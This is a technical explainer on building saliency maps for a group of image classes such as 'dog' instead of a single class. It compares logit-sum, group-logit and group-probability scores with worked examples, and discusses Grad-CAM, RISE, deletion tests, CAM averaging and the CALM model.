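# Explaining a superclass instead of a single class: group-level and class-level saliency maps in image classifiers

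## What a saliency map explains, and what changes when the target is a group

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a score for each of its classes. A saliency map is a heatmap over the picture that shows how important each pixel or region is to one of those scores. Researchers use these maps to find out what a network relies on, such as whether it recognises cows by the animal or by the grass around it. These maps nearly always explain a single narrow class. For example, if a classifier gives a photograph of a husky its highest score for "husky", the map marks the parts of the photograph that contribute to that score.

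Someone looking at the same photograph may ask the broader question of why the network took this animal for a dog at all. "Dog" is a superclass, or group (written G), meaning a set of the classifier's classes treated as one category. Researchers disagree about how to make a map for the broader question and whether it would differ from the map for "husky". Much of the disagreement stems from how classifiers produce their outputs.

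### Logits and probabilities

The last layer of a classifier gives every class c a raw score, the logit, written z_c. A logit can take any value. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

The sum in the denominator runs over all the classes, so each probability depends on every logit. For example, suppose a classifier with three classes gives an image logits of 5 for husky, 4 for malamute (a similar sled dog) and 1 for tabby cat. The probabilities are then 72%, 27% and 1%. Altering the image so that the malamute logit falls to 2 and the others stay the same raises the husky probability to 94%, although the image contains no more evidence for a husky than before.

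In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) generated images to maximise a class's logit, z_c, rather than its probability, p_c, because an optimiser can raise p_c just by lowering the other classes' logits. Their saliency maps use logits too. The choice affects the map because the gradient of p_c equals p_c times the difference between the gradient of z_c and the probability-weighted average of all the classes' logit gradients. Unlike a map of the husky logit, a map of the husky probability therefore subtracts some of what huskies share with malamutes. Both kinds of map are in use, as Xie, Li and colleagues (2023) note in *Two-Stage Holistic and Contrastive Explanation of Image Classification*, so the question "why husky?" is slightly ambiguous even for a single class.

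### How a map comes out of a score

The simplest method, from Simonyan and colleagues, uses the gradient directly. It computes how fast the chosen logit changes as each pixel changes, drops the sign, and keeps the largest value across the pixel's colour channels. The gradient indicates importance because the network is roughly linear close to the given image, and in a linear function the size of a pixel's weight is its importance. The method needs only one backward pass through the network, but its maps tend to be noisy. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) raises a more serious objection, that pixel-level gradient maps of this kind look nearly identical whichever class one picks, even for a cat and a dog in the same photograph. Such maps therefore have little chance of separating "husky" from "dog".

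Their alternative, Grad-CAM, uses a late convolutional layer, whose output is a stack of small grids called feature maps. Each map shows where in the image a learned pattern occurs.

1. Pass the image through the network and compute the gradient of the chosen logit with respect to every cell of every feature map.
2. Average the gradients over each feature map A^k. This gives the map one weight, α_k = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂z_c/∂A^k_ij, where Z is the number of cells.
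3. Add up the feature maps, each multiplied by its weight, and set negative totals to zero (an operation called ReLU), so that only evidence in favour of the class remains.

The saliency map has the resolution of the chosen layer (*Introduction to Computer Vision*, 2026). In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues describe, this is a grid of 14 by 14 cells, stretched to cover the whole photograph.

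Masking methods leave the inside of the network alone. In RISE, by Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), a program draws a random grid of 7 by 7 cells, switches each cell on or off with equal probability, enlarges the grid smoothly to the size of the image with a random shift, and darkens the image wherever the mask is off. It feeds the masked image to the classifier and notes the probability f of the chosen class. After N such trials (4,000 for one of their networks, 8,000 for another) the value of pixel λ is

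S(λ) ≈ 1 / (E[M] · N) × Σ_i f(image × M_i) · M_i(λ)

where M_i is the i-th mask and E[M] its expected value. In words, a pixel scores high if the class tended to do well whenever that pixel was visible. In one of their examples a network detected a cow in a photograph of sheep. The map for "cow" landed on the one black sheep in the flock, while the evidence for "sheep" came from the white ones.

The photograph and the network were the same in both cases, and only the target differed. Each of these methods needs a single number for its target, either to compute a gradient or to weight the masks, so none can explain "dog" until "dog" has a score. Grad-CAM allows such a score, because its target can be any differentiable output, even a word in a caption. The abstract of the Grad-CAM paper mentions logits for "dog", and its opening figure includes maps labelled "Dog", but the class behind those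 maps is "boxer". A reader could easily mistake an explanation of "boxer" for an explanation of "dog".

### A thousand classes and no "dog"

Most of these networks train on ImageNet, a collection of photographs that takes its categories from WordNet, a lexical database of English. WordNet sorts words into synsets, sets of synonyms that stand for one concept. Each ImageNet category corresponds to one noun synset, as *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) explains, so "crane" the bird and "crane" the machine are separate classes. WordNet also ranks its synsets from general to specific, so husky is below dog, which is below animal.

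The standard benchmark uses only 1,000 of ImageNet's categories. According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organisers chose them so that no category is an ancestor of another in the WordNet hierarchy, which rules out "dog" once any breed is included. In 2012 the organisers replaced 90 categories with dog breeds to test finer recognition, and *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) counts more than 100 breeds among the 1,000 classes. A network trained on these labels is a flat classifier, with a separate output for each breed and none for "dog". The labels don't include WordNet's information that a husky and a beagle are both dogs, so if the network treats them as related, it has learned this from their appearance.

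WordNet's level of detail is also very uneven. *BREEDS* (2020), which builds test sets from ImageNet's hierarchy, reports that the subtree under "dog" is 25 times the size of the one under "cat". Explaining "dog" therefore means combining far more outputs than explaining "cat", although the two questions look alike.

### One photograph, several questions

Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, propose a taxonomy for these questions with two axes. Granularity runs from a single class to a group. The reference frame is either pointwise, where the map shows the evidence for a target with no rival named, or contrastive, where it shows the evidence for the target against a stated alternative. For a photograph of a husky the combinations are these:

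| | Pointwise | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|
| **Class** | Why husky? | Why husky and not shih-tzu? |
| **Group** | Why dog? | Why dog and not cat? |

Mixed cases are also possible, such as "why husky and not other dogs?", which compares a class with the rest of its own group. *CASE* (2025) describes a method close to this. It finds the classes that the model most often confuses with the target, averages their gradients, and removes the component along that average from the target's gradient.

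The taxonomy is useful because the same map can be a good answer to one question and a poor answer to another. Fur texture may well separate a husky from a shih-tzu, but Elisha and colleagues observe that it may be irrelevant to why the animal is a dog and not a cat. A viewer who doesn't know which question the map addresses can easily misread it.

The two axes are less independent than they appear in the table. Elisha and colleagues say that a class-level explanation of a husky would bring out its fur pattern or blue eyes, the traits that separate huskies from other dogs. Those traits answer a contrastive question, whereas a map of the husky logit includes whatever raises that logit. A muzzle or a pair of upright ears may do so while also raising the logits of thirty other breeds. Shared evidence raises the scores of all or most classes in a group, while distinguishing evidence raises one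 class above the others. The method for computing a pointwise class map doesn't filter out shared evidence, and how much of it these maps contain has to be measured.

### Group-level, class-agnostic and coarse

Class-agnostic maps, which mark what matters to the network regardless of which output is being explained, are often mistaken for group-level maps. Changing the target from "dog" to "car" should change a group-level map, whereas a class-agnostic map has no target to change.

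A group-level map can also be confused with a map of coarse resolution, which marks large regions because its grid has few cells, since papers use the same terms for both. Elisha and colleagues use "coarse-grained" for questions about groups, but they also call one method's maps "coarse, diffuse", meaning that the highlighted areas are scattered and imprecise. Xie and colleagues use "fine-grained" both for classification that tells similar classes apart and for heatmaps that highlight small regions. The two properties need not go together. A 14-by-14 Grad-CAM map for "husky" has low spatial resolution but a specific target, while a pixel-by-pixel gradient of some score for "dog" would have high resolution and a broad target.

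The confusion also affects how methods are classified. Elisha and colleagues cite "class-agnostic or hierarchy-aware methods" as earlier work that can be read as group-level. Of the two they name, Neuron Shapley does not fit, but the method of Xie and colleagues does, because it treats a cluster of classes as a compound class with its own score and makes a map for that score.

In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) rank a network's filters, which are its learned pattern detectors, rather than the pixels of an image. They use the Shapley value from game theory, which divides a joint result among contributors according to what each adds to every possible subset of the others. In their main experiment, the joint result is the network's accuracy over all 1,000 ImageNet classes, so the ranking is class-agnostic. Silencing the ten top-ranked filters, out of 17,216, cut accuracy from 74% to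 38%, and silencing twenty cut it to 8%. A separate experiment produces class-level rankings by using the recall of one class at a time. For zebra, a detector of diagonal stripes was critical. Neither experiment targets a superclass or explains an individual image. The framework accepts any measure of performance, so it could produce a group-level ranking of filters from the network's recall on dogs as a whole, but Ghorbani and Zou did not do this.

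### Faithfulness and the deletion test

A map can look sensible and still be wrong about the network. Researchers call a map faithful if it accurately reflects what drives the model's output, whether or not a person would have picked the same regions. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a car on a road. If the classifier relies on the road, a map that highlights the road is correct, even though it would score poorly against a hand-drawn box around the car.

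They proposed the deletion test to get around this. A program ranks the pixels by their value on the map, blanks out the top few, runs the classifier again, and repeats until no pixels are left. It then plots the probability of the class against the fraction of pixels removed. If the map ranks the important pixels highest, the curve drops early and the area under it is small. With one standard network on ImageNet, the area was 0.108 for RISE and 0.123 for Grad-CAM, a modest advantage for RISE. The companion insertion test adds pixels to a blank or blurred canvas in the same order, and a good map makes the probability rise early.

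An image with blanked-out pixels is unlike anything in the training set, and the shape of a patch can act as evidence. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that a classifier may take an oval region on a plain canvas for a balloon. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion to insertion because deletion starts from the real photograph and so tests the classifier on images close to it. This argument is fair for the first steps of the curve but weak for the last, when most of the photograph is gone. Elisha and colleagues black out between 10% and 90% of the pixels and report that blurring and noise gave the same trends, which offers some reassurance about their comparisons between methods.

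The deletion test also needs a target score, which creates a further difficulty for groups. Suppose that, with the toy classifier, blacking out the husky's facial markings lowers the husky probability from 72% to 30% and raises the malamute probability from 27% to 69%. The markings strongly affect the husky probability, but the combined probability of the two sled dogs stays at 99%. A map that highlights the markings therefore passes the test when the target is husky and fails when it is the group.

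### Where a map for "dog" could come from

One proposal for getting a group-level map is to combine the scores of all the dog breeds into a single "dog" score and run an ordinary saliency method on it. Another is to make a map for each breed and then add or average the maps. A third is to define the group by confusion clusters, the sets of classes that the model often ranks together among its top predictions, rather than by WordNet. A fourth is to train a classifier on the label "dog", so that it produces a dog score directly. Finally, the ordinary map for "husky" may already show mostly what huskies have in common with other dogs, which would make these methods unnecessary.

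## Explaining the combined score of the group's classes

A formula can combine a flat classifier's outputs for the separate breeds into a single number for "dog". Xie and colleagues do this to give each of their compound classes a probability and a logit, so any saliency method that works for "husky" also works for the whole set. They apply this to confusion clusters, but the formula works for any group. Elisha and colleagues do much the same with groups from WordNet. They keep the core computation of each saliency method, such as backpropagation, and replace the class score with a function of several class scores.

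This approach needs no retraining and no new saliency method. The difficulty is choosing the formula for the combined score. There are three candidates, and in the same photograph the animal's body can count for "dog" under one formula and against it under another.

### Three scores for "dog"

The candidates are:

- the logit sum, S_G = Σ_{c∈G} z_c
- the group probability, p_G = Σ_{c∈G} p_c
- the group logit, z_G = log Σ_{c∈G} exp(z_c)

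Xie and colleagues define the second and third, which are consistent with each other. If a single class "dog" with logit z_G replaced all the dog breeds in the classifier, softmax would give it probability p_G and leave every other class's probability unchanged.

The score that Elisha and colleagues use is harder to identify. In their appendix, they start the explanation of a group from Σ f_c, the sum of f over the group's classes. In the main text, f_c is a softmax probability, which makes the sum p_G. But in the appendix's worked example, a version of Grad-CAM that contrasts two classes, f_A and f_B are logits, which would make the sum S_G. They don't specify which they mean for the group, and the two scores can produce very different maps.

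Since the classes exclude one another, the sum of their probabilities, p_G, is exactly the probability that the dog is a husky or a malamute or a beagle. Adding their logits to get S_G is more like "and", because the exponential of S_G is the product of the exponentials of the members' logits. A single breed with a very low logit can therefore pull the score down however well the photograph matches the others, even though a photograph of one dog shouldn't have to look like every breed.

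### How much each breed counts

The gradients make this precise. Write ∇z_c for the gradient of a class's logit with respect to the pixels, or to the cells of a feature map. Write p(c|G) = p_c / p_G for the probability of class c given that the answer is somewhere in the group. Finally, let z_R be the group logit of the rest, meaning all the classes outside G. Then:

∇S_G = Σ_{c∈G} ∇z_c

∇z_G = Σ_{c∈G} p(c|G) ∇z_c

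∇p_G = p_G (1 − p_G) (∇z_G − ∇z_R)

The logit sum gives every member a weight of one. The group logit weights each member by its share of the group's probability, p_c / p_G, because differentiating the logarithm gives exp(z_c) divided by the sum of exponentials over the group. The third line follows because p_G = exp(z_G) / (exp(z_G) + exp(z_R)), which is the logistic function of z_G − z_R and therefore has slope p_G(1 − p_G).

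The difference z_G − z_R is also the group's log-odds, log(p_G / (1 − p_G)). Its gradient is the bracket in the third line without the factor in front, and the gradient of log p_G is the same bracket times (1 − p_G). For any one photograph, the gradients of p_G, log p_G and the log-odds therefore point in the same direction and differ only in length. Most programs rescale each heatmap to its own maximum before displaying it, so the three gradient maps usually look identical.

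To illustrate the weights, suppose a classifier with four classes gives a photograph logits of 3 for husky, 2 for malamute, 1 for cat and 0 for car. The probabilities are 64%, 24%, 9% and 3%, so the group "dog" has 88%, and husky makes up 73% of that. Two features of the photograph affect the logits. The animal's body adds 2 to the logit of each dog class, and its face mask, the pattern of markings around a husky's eyes, adds 1 to the husky logit only. The rest of each logit is constant.

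The gradient of the logit sum is 4 for the body and 1 for the face mask. The gradient of the group logit is 2 for the body and 0.731 for the face mask, because the face mask affects only the husky, which has 73% of the weight. Both scores rank the body first, and the choice of score hardly matters when both breeds are plausible.

We now add a third breed, chihuahua, with a logit of −5. The large body contributes −6 to this logit. The classifier gives the breed a probability of 0.02%, so it barely affects the prediction, and the gradient of z_G for the body falls only from 2 to 1.998. But the logit sum S_G gives the chihuahua the same weight as the husky, so the gradient of S_G for the body is now 2 + 2 − 6 = −2. A map of S_G therefore shows the body as evidence against "dog", even though removing the body would lower the probability of "dog" from 88% to 63%.

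The problem could be far worse with ImageNet's more than 100 dog breeds. The husky would have less than 1% of the weight in the logit sum, and most of the rest would go to breeds to which the classifier gives almost no probability. The gradients of those breeds needn't all be negative, and they may partly cancel, but they needn't have anything to do with the decision that the map is supposed to explain.

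Giving every breed equal weight, as the logit sum does, has some appeal for someone who wants to see what is typical of dogs in general. By contrast, if the classifier gives husky a probability of 99%, the map of the group logit z_G is almost entirely the map of the husky logit. This may disappoint a user who expected something more general, but the classifier did arrive at "dog" by way of "husky", and a faithful map should show that. The logit sum wouldn't reliably show the general features either, because it also counts whatever lowers the scores of unlikely breeds.

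### Adding the same function to every logit

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) use this fact to object to logit maps in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*. If we add any function g of the image to all of a network's logits, the factor exp(g) cancels from the softmax, so the new network gives the same probabilities on every image. But the gradient of every logit changes by ∇g, so we can produce any map we like by choosing g. They conclude that an individual logit and its gradient are meaningless on their own.

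The problem affects some group scores more than others. The gradient of z_G changes by ∇g, and the gradient of S_G changes by ∇g times the number of classes in the group. The log-odds do not change, because g appears in both z_G and z_R and cancels. For the same reason, p_G and its maps do not change either.

In the example with four classes, let g be minus 2 times the body feature. The logits drop to 1, 0, −1 and −2, and the probabilities remain 64%, 24%, 9% and 3%. In this second network the body contributes nothing to the dogs and −2 to the cat and the car. The body is just as important as before for telling dogs from the rest, but a map of z_G leaves it out altogether. The gradients for each score, with the body first and the face mask second, are:

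| Score | Original network | With chihuahua added | With g added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit sum S_G | (4, 1) | (−2, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Group logit z_G | (2, 0.731) | (1.998, 0.731) | (0, 0.731) |
| Group probability p_G | (0.210, 0.077) | (0.210, 0.077) | (0.210, 0.077) |
| Log-odds z_G − z_R | (2, 0.731) | (1.998, 0.731) | (2, 0.731) |

The objection also applies to contrastive maps. To contrast two classes, Elisha and colleagues use f_A − f_B, which is safe even with logits because g cancels. To contrast a class with a group, they subtract the sum of the group's scores from the score of the class. If those scores are logits, the result changes by (1 − |G|)g, where |G| is the number of classes in the group. Their group "car" has ten classes, so the contrast between one class and that group would change by −9g. Their contrast between two groups is safe with logits only if the groups are the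 same size. These problems don't arise with probabilities.

Xie and colleagues largely avoid the problem in their final heatmaps. They subtract the map of all the other clusters from the map of the chosen cluster, which removes g if the underlying saliency method is linear in the score. This requires at least two clusters, so when all the top classes fall into one, they show the map of that cluster's own score, which is ambiguous again if the score is a logit.

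Kim, Choe and colleagues (2021), in *Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution*, raise a related objection to CAM, the predecessor of Grad-CAM. CAM applies to networks that compute a grid of scores for each class and average it to get the logit, and it displays that grid as the map. Adding the same constant to every class's grid leaves the predictions unchanged but changes the map, because different cells are then above zero. Rescaling each map by its lowest and highest values fixes this, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, but CAM still fails other requirements, such as that the map's values add up to the model's output. Their constant cannot change a gradient map because it has no gradient, whereas Srinivas and Fleuret's g can because it varies with the image.

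It is less clear how much this matters for networks used in practice. Nobody adds an arbitrary g on purpose, and ordinary training is unlikely to produce one. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, derive that the derivative of the usual training loss with respect to a logit is p_c − t_c, where t_c is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. These derivatives add up to zero over the classes. In a network with a linear last layer, plain gradient descent therefore never changes the sum of the classes' weight vectors, and weight decay, which is often added to shrink all weights a little at each step, only makes that sum smaller. The average of all the logits should then stay nearly constant from image to image, so in practice a logit map roughly compares the class with the average of all 1,000 classes. This gives the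 map a definite meaning, but not a very useful one, because most of those classes have nothing to do with the photograph.

Srinivas and Fleuret also ask why logit maps look sensible when they could look like anything, and propose a different answer. A logit can be read as a measure, on a logarithmic scale, of how likely the network considers the image to be, as an example of the class. The logits then define a hidden model of images, and if this model resembles the real distribution, its gradients should follow real features. To test this, they trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with an extra term that pushed the hidden model towards the data. The gradient maps became more structured and more explanatory, but accuracy fell from 78.0% to 72.2%. Pushing the hidden model away from the data made the maps worse.

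This reading provides the best argument for using the group logit. If exp(z_c) measures how likely the image is as a husky photograph, then adding such terms over all the breeds measures how likely it is as a photograph of any dog. The map of z_G would then address "why dog?" without comparing dogs with other classes, whereas the log-odds always compare dogs with everything else. The argument depends on how good the hidden model is. Srinivas and Fleuret recommend running deletion tests on probabilities or accuracy rather than logits, since a fall in a logit reflects the hidden model of images and not the classification. For a group-level map, this means tracking p_G.

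### The husky map contains the dog map

The probability of a class is the probability of its group times its probability within the group. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log p_c = log p_G + log p(c|G)

The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so the gradient map of log p_husky is exactly the map of log p_dog plus the map of log p(husky | dog). This holds for any network with a softmax and any group that includes the class.

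In the example, the probability-weighted average of the logit gradients over all four classes is 0.881 × 2 = 1.762 for the body and 0.644 for the face mask. The first two rows below show the gradients of the husky logit, (2, 1), and the group logit, (2, 0.731), after subtracting this average. The third row is the difference between the first two.

| Target | Body | Face mask |
|---|---|---|
| log p_husky | 0.238 | 0.356 |
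| log p_dog | 0.238 | 0.087 |
| log p(husky given dog) | 0 | 0.269 |

The face mask is the most important feature for "husky", and the body is the most important for "dog". The body belongs entirely to the group part because it supports both breeds equally. About three quarters of the face mask's effect distinguishes the husky from the malamute, and the other quarter supports "dog", since anything that makes a husky more likely also makes a dog more likely. So even a faithful map of "dog" includes both what dogs have in common and, with less weight, the evidence that distinguishes the predicted breed.

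The size of each part depends on where the classifier is still in doubt. The group part is

∇log p_G = (1 − p_G) (∇z_G − ∇z_R)

and the within-group part has the same form one level down, with the class in place of the group and the other members in place of the rest:

∇log p(c|G) = (1 − p(c|G)) (∇z_c − ∇z_{G without c})

As the classifier becomes certain that the animal is a dog, the factor 1 − p_G approaches zero, and so does the group part. If the logits of the cat and the car are 5 lower than before, "dog" has a probability of 99.9%, and the gradient of log p_husky becomes 0.002 for the body and 0.270 for the face mask. The body has almost disappeared from the husky map, although it still contributes as much to the logits as before. If the classifier is instead sure that a dog could only be a husky but unsure whether the animal is a dog, the within-group part approaches zero and the maps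 for "husky" and "dog" coincide.

The same split works for logits, because z_c = z_G + log p(c|G). In the example, (2, 1) is the sum of (2, 0.731) and (0, 0.269). The body has twice the weight of the face mask in the husky logit map, but the face mask has the larger weight in the map of log p_husky. The within-group part is the same for logits and log-probabilities, and adding a function g to every logit does not change it. All the ambiguity in logit maps is therefore in the group part, which is a problem for explaining the group.

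### Logits or probabilities in practice

Researchers have argued about logits and probabilities mainly for single classes, but most of the arguments carry over to groups. Lerma and Lucas generally favour probabilities. Besides the problem of the added function, they point out that the gradient of the correct class's log-probability captures the whole effect of a pixel on the training loss, while using logits requires the gradients of all the classes. The equivalent for a group is log p_G, since −log p_G would be the network's loss if the label were just "dog".

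They make an exception for methods such as Grad-CAM, which use the gradient at a single image. When a probability is close to 1, its gradient is close to zero, and they suggest that logits may then work better. This problem is more common with groups, because p_G is never smaller than the probability of any member, and a classifier can split its probability between two breeds while still giving "dog" a probability close to 1. The log-odds of p_G seem the best solution. Their gradient has the same direction as the gradient of p_G but lacks the factor that vanishes, and they don't change when the same function is added to all the logits.

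Lerma and Lucas also suggest using log-probabilities. In their example, switching from probabilities to log-probabilities made a barely visible difference to Grad-CAM but changed the maps of RSI Grad-CAM, a variant that adds up gradients over a series of images leading from a baseline to the photograph. For any one image, the two gradients differ only by a single factor, which rescaling the map removes. That factor varies between the images in the series, so rescaling can't remove it from the RSI Grad-CAM sum.

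The experimental evidence is mixed. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) reports that CAM-family methods tend to do better when they explain probabilities, and that methods that integrate gradients along a path do better with logits. Both findings contradict the advice of Lerma and Lucas. Simple gradient methods sometimes did better with probabilities and sometimes with logits.

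A result from *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) may explain why probabilities suit Grad-CAM. Before the final ReLU, the Grad-CAM map of a class's probability equals a weighted sum of differences between logit maps:

E_c(probability) = p_c Σ_{k≠c} p_k (E_c − E_k)

where E_k is the Grad-CAM map of the logit of class k. If the husky map also highlights a cat in the same photograph, subtracting the cat map removes it. The version for a group follows from the gradient of p_G, and it subtracts the map of everything outside the group while leaving the members alone. A map of p_dog therefore doesn't subtract the malamute's evidence from the husky's, as a map of p_husky does.

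Some of the evidence for probabilities is partly circular. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"*, re-examined a contrastive method by Wang and Wang and confirmed that backpropagating from a softmax output gives a weighted contrast with the other classes. They also note that all the results are measured by class probability, which favours methods that target it. At the group level, a deletion test that measures p_G would likewise favour a map of p_G, so the case for p_G over z_G rests more on the algebra than on such scores.

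### Which methods add up over classes

Some saliency methods are linear in the score, meaning that the map of a sum of scores is the sum of their maps. Plain gradients are linear if their signs are kept. Integrated Gradients is also linear. It averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline, such as a black image, to the photograph, then multiplies the average by the change in each pixel. Shapley values are linear because they average the changes in the score as features are added in every possible order. RISE is linear if the same masks are used for every score, because its formula in effect takes a weighted average of the classifier's outputs.

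For these methods, the map of p_G is the sum of the maps of the members' probabilities, and the map of S_G is the sum of the maps of their logits. The group logit is not a sum of class scores, so its map can't be computed by adding class maps in this way. Its gradient at one image is a weighted sum of the logit gradients, but Integrated Gradients uses gradients at many images, and the weights p(c|G) change from one image to the next.

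The split of log p_husky, by contrast, is a sum, so it holds for every linear method. In the example with four classes, using Shapley values where an "absent" feature contributes nothing, the dog part is 0.696 for the body and 0.227 for the face mask. The within-group part is 0 for the body and 0.380 for the face mask. The totals for "husky" are therefore 0.696 and 0.607, so the body ranks first for the class as well as for the group. The gradient ranked the face mask first for "husky" because it considers only small changes to a photograph that the network already classifies as a dog. Shapley values also include cases where the body is missing and the classification as a dog is still uncertain. The sum is exact for both methods, but the relative sizes of the parts depend on the method as well as the network.

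Grad-CAM is linear until its last step, the ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. After that step, the group and within-group parts may no longer add up to the class map. Suppose that in one cell of the grid the group part is 0.4 and the within-group part is −0.3, perhaps because the cell shows an ear that suggests a dog but fits a malamute better than a husky. The husky map has 0.1 in that cell, but applying the ReLU to each part before adding them gives 0.4. In the chihuahua example, the ReLU would set the body's negative value in the logit sum to zero, so the map of "dog" would leave out the body and give the viewer no sign that anything had gone wrong.

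Elisha and colleagues leave out the ReLU in their contrastive Grad-CAM because the negative values carry information about the alternative. Leaving it out also makes sense when splitting a class map into its two parts. The gradient maps of Simonyan and colleagues have a similar defect because they drop the sign of the gradient.

Kim and colleagues avoid the difficulty by changing the network. The last layers of their model, CALM, compute a joint probability for each class and location, which is the probability that the image belongs to the class and that the cue for recognising it is at that location. The map of a class displays these values, which add up to p_c. Adding the maps of several classes gives a map that adds up to p_G, with no negative values to clip. One of their examples shows a photograph of an Afghan hound with a single map for all the dog classes of ImageNet. CALM cannot explain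 a classifier already in use, because it requires training a new network from scratch, and this network loses some accuracy.

The idea of a compound class does not depend on linearity. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues, July 2026) describes SEAMS, a method that searches for a small part of the image sufficient to preserve an output. SEAMS gives every pixel a visibility between 0 and 1 and replaces what it hides with a mixture of a distorted and a blurred copy of the image. It adjusts the visibilities over 2,000 steps, which take about 40 seconds per image, to show as little as possible while keeping the chosen output close to its original value.

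The output can be any differentiable quantity. Trędowicz and colleagues use class probabilities and two kinds of internal representation, and the choice affects how much of the image is needed. On ten test images, preserving one network's class probability took about 1.7% of the image, while preserving its summary of the whole picture took 8.6%. The group probability or the log-odds could also be used as the output. In the example with four classes, hiding the husky's face mask lowers the probability of "husky" from 64% to 40% but that of "dog" only from 88% to 80%, so a search for "dog" could leave the markings out with little loss of probability.

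Trędowicz and colleagues warn that these results are not importance maps in the usual sense. In a photograph with a basket of strawberries, SEAMS tends to keep only one or a few, because those are enough. Likewise, in a photograph of a husky and a beagle, a search that preserved p_dog might keep only one dog, whereas a gradient map of p_dog could mark both.

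## Adding up the maps of the individual classes

A group-level map can also be built by adding up the finished maps of related classes. Kim and colleagues do this on the assumption that each map marks a different part of the same kind of body. Their example is CUB, a dataset of photographs of 200 bird species. All the birds have a head, beak, breast, wings, belly, legs and tail, but a network may recognise one species by its beak and another by its wing. The map of a single species then covers a small part of the bird, and the maps of all 200 together should cover most of it.

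On this view, a group-level map shows the union of the subclasses' features. *Label Granularity Skew in Federated Learning with Hierarchical Image Classification* (2026) instead defines the features of a superclass as the intersection of its subclasses' features. A husky's face mask is in the union of dog features but not in the intersection, since most breeds lack one. The intersection corresponds to shared evidence, which is probably what most people want from an answer to "why dog?". The union suits object localisation, which is why Kim and colleagues added up maps. They point out that localisation should find the whole object, whereas a saliency map locates the cues that set a class apart, usually a small part of the object.

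### A network whose class maps add up to a probability

CALM, their model, treats the location of the cue as a hidden variable, z. For an image x and a class y, it splits the joint probability into two factors:

p(y, z | x) = p(y | x, z) p(z | x)

The computation has four steps.

1. A standard network, modified to give a finer grid than usual, turns the photograph into 28 by 28 cells of features.
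2. One small layer converts the features of each cell into a probability for every class, p(y | x, z).
3. Another small layer gives each cell the probability that the cue is there, p(z | x). These add up to one over the grid.
4. Multiplying the two gives the joint probability for each class and cell, and adding over the cells gives the probability of the class, p(y | x).

Training needs only the usual class labels, not the location of the cue. There are two training methods. Marginal likelihood minimises the ordinary loss, −log Σ_z p(y, z | x), where y is the correct class and z is the location. Expectation-maximisation (EM) uses the current network to estimate where the cue for the correct class lies, then adjusts the network to raise log p(y, z | x), weighting each location by its estimated probability. Kim and colleagues derive the EM loss as an upper bound on the ordinary one.

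These joint probabilities are the map of the class, and the map of a group is their sum:

Σ_{y∈G} p(y, z | x)

The sum is exact because the classes exclude one another. To illustrate, suppose a photograph has only three locations, with probabilities of 0.5 for the face, 0.4 for the body and 0.1 for the background. The joint probabilities might be:

| | Face | Body | Background | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
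| Husky | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.61 |
| Malamute | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.26 |
| Cat | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Dog (husky + malamute) | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.87 |

The body has less than half the face's value in the husky map but 80% of the face's value in the dog map. Adding the malamute map spreads the values over more of the animal, and they still sum to exactly the group probability p_G.

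CALM's loss of accuracy may have to do with how it combines locations. Suppose one cell fits a husky and a malamute equally well, and another fits a husky and a cat equally well. An ordinary network averages the two cells' logits and gives the husky, the only class that fits both, a probability close to 100%. CALM averages probabilities, so it gives the husky 50% if the cells have equal weight. It can't give any class a higher probability than that class has at its best single location. This restriction is milder in practice because each cell's features depend on a wide area of the photograph.

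### Why averaged CAMs lack this property

Many users would rather keep their existing classifier and average its CAMs. Whether the average is meaningful depends on how the CAMs are processed first. According to *CREAM* (2022), the cells of a class's raw CAM add up to that class's score. Raw CAMs can therefore be added without error, but the result explains the logit sum S_G, which weights every breed equally. Adding raw CAMs can't produce a map of p_G, because the network applies softmax after pooling the cells, so the probability is not a sum of contributions from separate locations.

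CAM programs usually normalise each map before displaying it, either by setting negative values to zero and dividing by the maximum, or by stretching the map so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest 1. If we stretch the husky and malamute maps from the table and then average them, the body ranks above the face, with 0.70 for the body, 0.57 for the face and 0 for the background. Stretching the exact dog map puts the face first, with 1 for the face and 0.77 for the body. The order changes because stretching multiplies differences in the malamute map by 6.7 and those in the husky map by only 2.7, although the malamute is the less probable breed.

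Improbable members can distort the average more. If the network also gives a chihuahua a probability of 0.12%, split into 0.0001 for the face, 0.0001 for the body and 0.001 for the background, the exact dog map hardly changes. But the stretched chihuahua map has a value of 1 for the background, so the average of the three maps becomes 0.38 for the face, 0.47 for the body and 0.33 for the background. This makes the background look nearly as important as the face.

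Normalising removes the arbitrary constant that can distort a raw CAM, but normalised maps don't add up to any score. A user of an ordinary classifier who wants maps that add up to a score therefore has to use the raw ones, even though that score is questionable.

### Choosing which classes to combine

For the maps to cover a body together, the classes must have the same kind of body. Kim and colleagues chose the groups for ImageNet by hand. They arranged the 1,000 classes in a tree using WordNet, with "entity" at the root, and worked down level by level. At each node they judged whether all the classes below it shared the same object structure. If so, they made those classes a group and stopped there; otherwise they moved on to the node's children. "Organism", "animal", "chordate", "mammal", "placental" and "carnivore" all fail this test before "canine" passes, with 116 classes.

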